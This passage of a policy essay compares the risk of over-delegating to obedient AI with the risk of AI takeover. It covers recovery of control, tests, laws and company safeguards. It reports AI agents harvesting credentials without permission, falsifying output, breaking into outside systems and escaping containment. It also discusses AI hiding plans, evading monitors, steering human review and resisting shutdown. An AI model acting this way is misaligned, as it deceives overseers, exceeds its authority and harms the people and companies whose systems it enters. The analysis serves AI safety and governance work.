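- pursuing unintended goals in new situations
- gradual drift in a model's behavior

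It then grades the overall situation from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, the indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's agents collected credentials without permission, falsified output and compromised a real company's systems, which resembles level 4. But they did so during training and tests, which the scale links to milder warnings. Grading the severity of the behavior separately from its setting would avoid this problem.

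The scale also has a large gap because all seven indicators concern the behavior of AI systems. The power grid with an obedient AI and no engineers could stay at level 0 until it failed. RAND's measures could also look normal while a fully staffed control room faced an AI that was hiding its plans, so a government would need both kinds of measurement.

The invented ranking also assumed that people reverse the problems they notice. If people notice nine in ten dangerous shifts toward AI and reverse half of those, they prevent 45% of the risk, and takeover ranks first. If they reverse only a third, they prevent 30%, and delegation still ranks first. In the Robodebt case, tribunal members noticed the error early, but the government kept making it for years.

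### Getting control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a loss of control as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. Going a long time without control, or failing to regain it by a particular date, is not enough to show this. Occupied Norway had little say over its own government in 1942, but Norwegians had a real prospect of getting their country back because Germany had powerful enemies. A country today might have far more influence than Norway had then, but a much worse chance of keeping it.

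The analysis expresses total existential risk as

*P*(existential) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent loss without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome after a global catastrophe. It supplies no values for these terms. As an invented example, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a *Q* of 75% give a risk of 5%. If there is also a 10% chance of losing influence permanently without any catastrophe, the total is 15%, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss two thirds of it.

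Boudreaux gives three reasons why humans might not recover from a loss of agency. People might lack the necessary skills, removing AI from many institutions at once might be too costly and complex, and the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. The first two result from dependence on AI. The third applies to delegation only if the systems would refuse a human order, in which case the loss of control has become active.

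Lost skills can be slow and expensive to recover, even for a rich and motivated organization. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had left. Relearning it took years and tens of millions of dollars. Engineers discovered that the material needed an impurity whose importance the original workers had never understood. The agency did succeed, so the case doesn't show that such losses are permanent.

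Recovery might be harder if a whole society lost its knowledge. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which people who learn for their own benefit also add to what everyone knows. AI advice gives them less reason to learn. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of the advice. The model can also have a tipping point, a level below which a community can't sustain its shared knowledge. The result is theoretical, and nobody has located such a point in a real society. It suggests that an AI's reliability may be a poor guide to whether people could manage without it.

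After a takeover, people trying to regain control would also face an opponent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, which was hard to prevent and led to 17 years of military rule. It compares a gradual loss to the Flash Crash, because traders had spent years automating the market before it collapsed within minutes.

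Both analogies are weakest on reversibility, because the market recovered the same day and Chile eventually returned to democracy. The dictator Augusto Pinochet lost a 1988 referendum on staying in power, and the other military commanders refused to help him ignore the result. An AI that ruled through copies of itself might have no commanders who could refuse.

Software can be hard to remove even when it has no strategy. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onward. Security companies cut many of them off from the worm's makers, but infected machines were still turning up years later. A capable AI could also hide its copies and move them when people came close to finding them. But it would need powerful computers and a lot of electricity, which are much easier to detect than a worm on an old office machine.

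A successful takeover would probably be harder to reverse than the same degree of dependence on obedient AI. Obedient systems could even help train their human replacements. The greater worry with delegation is that people might not try to reverse it until doing so had become extremely difficult.

### Tests that could change the estimates

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations measure whether they could restore human decision-making. An institution could test this by running for a week without its AI, a longer version of the grid company's yearly switch-off. A hospital can get through one day by postponing operations, but within a week its staff have to decide for themselves who needs treatment first. Observers could record how much of the normal work the staff completed, how many serious mistakes they made and whether they had to call in outsiders. To limit the danger to patients,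 the hospital could start with one ward and keep the AI ready to be switched back on.

Accidents provide some evidence of this kind. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems. Hospital staff went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months. Care continued because staff could still make medical decisions without computers. If an AI had been making those decisions for ten years, staff might not have been able to take over.

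A week without AI would show whether people can manage without it, but not whether they can still set policy themselves. To test that, the national bank's directors could ask staff to write a lending policy for one region without AI, put it into effect for three months and judge the results themselves. To check whether the AI controls the agenda, they could ask an independent team to list the options and compare that list with the AI's. If the AI kept leaving out options that the directors would have chosen, they would know that their votes gave them less control than they thought.

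If the bank failed such a test, hired and trained people, and still failed several years later, that would suggest a lasting loss and not just dependence. If most institutions recovered quickly, that would be a good reason to lower the estimate for delegation.

To study takeover, a company could tell an AI system in an isolated network to avoid removal, and measure how long defenders took to find and delete every copy. If the defenders failed, the company would learn that it could not contain even a system it knew was there and trying to avoid removal. Success would be less informative, because a future system might be more capable and might hide its resistance.

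## What each view asks companies and governments to do

If a government had $100 million to reduce the risks from the AI that runs its power grid, an official who considers delegation the greater danger would spend it on engineers who can run the grid by hand. An official who fears takeover more would spend it on testing the AI and securing the computers it runs on. Neither plan would do much about the other danger.

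### What the two sides want

People who fear delegation want a named person to be responsible for each important decision, with enough time to study it and the authority to refuse. For an electricity grid, this could mean limiting how many power cuts one engineer may approve in a shift and forbidding her dismissal for refusing one.

They also want companies to bear more of the losses they cause. Ordinary liability fails when a disaster would bankrupt the company, so the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Suppose a water company that dropped its review would also cause a minor poisoning about once a century. With the earlier figures, a penalty of more than $250 million per poisoning would make both rivals keep their engineers, and a company worth $500 million could pay it. But it would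 be hard to prove in court that a small accident could have been a huge one.

To preserve skills, people have to practice them even when they don't need them. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in case GPS failed. Companies and governments could also keep some decisions off limits to machines. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse a decision that seriously affects them if a machine made it alone.

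Those who fear takeover want better alignment research, testing of new models before anyone uses them, secure containment and slower development. Most of these demands apply to the few companies that build the strongest models, before a bank or hospital buys one. MIRI goes further, calling for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Existing rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly addresses delegation. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including those that help keep electricity and water supplies safe. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The grid company with no engineers would fail that requirement.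 But the law sets no minimum time for a decision, and it exempts military systems.

The EU originally wanted most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the deadline to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and infrastructure.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what the takeover camp wants. As Stix and colleagues explain, it treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

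California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on developers. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under the deception clause, if at all.

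SB 53 may not last in its present form. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though Congress had not enacted it by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). California is meanwhile suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments.

On nuclear weapons there is only a political statement from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement addresses the most dangerous form of delegation, and it would also deny a hostile AI the authority to launch. However, it provides for no inspections and doesn't cover software that interprets warnings, which was the problem in the earlier story of two states misreading each other. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went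 further by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out, though a later president can drop that promise.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Many want to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which would limit delegation in war. The UN expert group had until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement, but it works by consensus, so one military power can block it. No treaty specifically on these weapons is in force. If Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, such a ban would probably not have prevented it.

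### The proposals of 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both training and release.
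- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A much stronger model could not help improve the next one until a waiting period had passed.
- Models would have to meet higher safety standards as their abilities grew.

Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

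In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the shorter wait of 14 days, comparing it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of self-improvement to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter, since the company could keep using its older models for the same research. Still, safety researchers may use the new model during the wait, which gives them a small head start.

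OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. From September 20 to October 1, it also stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI bases its approach on safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that matching their rigor will be hard because each new level of ability brings surprises.

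On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports.

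These measures mainly concern how developers handle their models, and none would require the grid company to keep any engineers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers more of the delegation problem. It calls for tests that still work when a model detects signs that it is being tested. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their staff may struggle to understand the oversight. If they do, a company could passively lose control of the systems it relies on to prevent a takeover.

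The Consensus adds societal resilience as a research area, because attempts to prevent harm have had gaps. But it says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that companies need stronger incentives as well as more research.

### When approval becomes a formality

Rules that require human approval depend on people being able to catch a machine's mistakes. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. He also warned that the promise of oversight can make officials more comfortable adopting a faulty system.

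Suppose the national bank's AI makes 1,000 lending decisions a day, ten of them bad, and the law requires a loan officer to approve every one. In an eight-hour day she has about 29 seconds for each, and she might catch one bad decision. If software instead picked out the 50 riskiest for her to review, she could spend almost ten minutes on each. If those 50 included six of the bad decisions and she caught 90% of those, she would stop more than five a day on average.

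A strict approval rule would forbid this better arrangement. But the arrangement depends on the software that picks the 50 decisions, and a misaligned AI could keep its worst decisions off the list. The bank could reduce that risk by having a separate, very simple program add a few randomly chosen decisions to the list.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's automated score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the law on such decisions by having an employee click "approve".

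### Defenses that can't wait for people

People were slow to stop OpenAI's model when it reached the internet in September. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If a model reaches the internet, the work pauses automatically.

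People who fear delegation have little reason to object to this kind of automation, because a mistaken halt wastes some computing time and staff can restart the work. The Chicago exchange's five-second stop during the Flash Crash was safe for the same reason.

Automatic defenses are more dangerous when their actions can't be undone. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet. A slower process would have saved them but might have failed to stop a real missile.

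Cyberattacks raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to get advanced AI to defenders while it still gives them an advantage over attackers. A hospital might need AI to isolate an infected network within seconds, but isolating the wrong one could cut doctors off from patients' records. Defenders who rely on AI may also forget how to work without it. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned system gains much of its power by running its developer's cybersecurity.

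One compromise is to let the AI take only temporary steps. It could isolate the hospital's network for ten minutes, then reconnect it unless a person extended the order. This would not work for missiles, but governments can reduce the need for speed, as the Soviet Union did with its policy of waiting.

### Who controls the controllers

Two developers of very powerful AI are easier to inspect than 20, and there are fewer chances for one to make a fatal mistake. But having only two also leaves fewer rivals to resist a developer or president who uses AI to seize power. Partly for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, and prefer to make society better at withstanding failures.

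AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Expensive tests do favor companies that can afford them. However, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies near the frontier, which are all rich already, and would let outsiders block Anthropic's own models.

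Leaving the companies to regulate themselves concentrates power too. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027 that would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into a portal of Australia's Medicare system but did not tell the Australian government until September 10.

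A government with the power to stop any training run could abuse it by halting its critics' models and sparing its friends'. Dividing the power would help. For instance, an independent regulator could be allowed to order a short halt but need a court's approval to extend it. Evaluators could also check models for secret loyalties to a company or politician. Ordinary alignment research might not include this test, because a model loyal to its owner looks well aligned.

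### Measures that help with both dangers

Giving AI systems fewer permissions would reduce both dangers. Stix and colleagues recommend granting each system only the permissions it needs to do its job. The grid's AI needs to read meters and adjust supply, but not to change the engineers' passwords. Without that permission, a hostile AI would find it harder to lock people out, and people who know how to manage passwords would keep doing that work. Stix and colleagues add that ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control even if someone solved alignment, so these limits would remain useful.

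The grid company's yearly switch-off would test the AI as well as the staff, because it would show whether the AI stopped when told to. But an AI that planned to resist later might cooperate with every drill.

Public reporting of incidents would also help if it covered customers as well as developers. A developer would report a model that evaded its monitors, and a bank would report that it could not reverse its AI's decisions for a week. Regulators could then see both kinds of failure before they became common.

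The usual objections are that such measures cost too much and help competitors. For a power grid, the cost is modest: fifty extra engineers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or $5 for each of two million households. Most grid companies also have a local monopoly, so they would not lose customers to a less careful rival. A bank has more reason to worry about losing customers, unless the rule covers every bank in its market.

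Delay is hardest for AI developers. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead. Anthropic also has to satisfy investors, which The Straits Times suggests is one reason its waiting period is so short. Slowing down together would keep the companies from falling behind one another but might break competition law. TechSpot reports that their calls for a slowdown have already helped prompt an antitrust suit.

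A law would be safer for AI developers than a private agreement, since it could bind every American developer and state what cooperation it allowed. It would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are no more than six to twelve months behind. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them trust each other but does not commit either to slow down.
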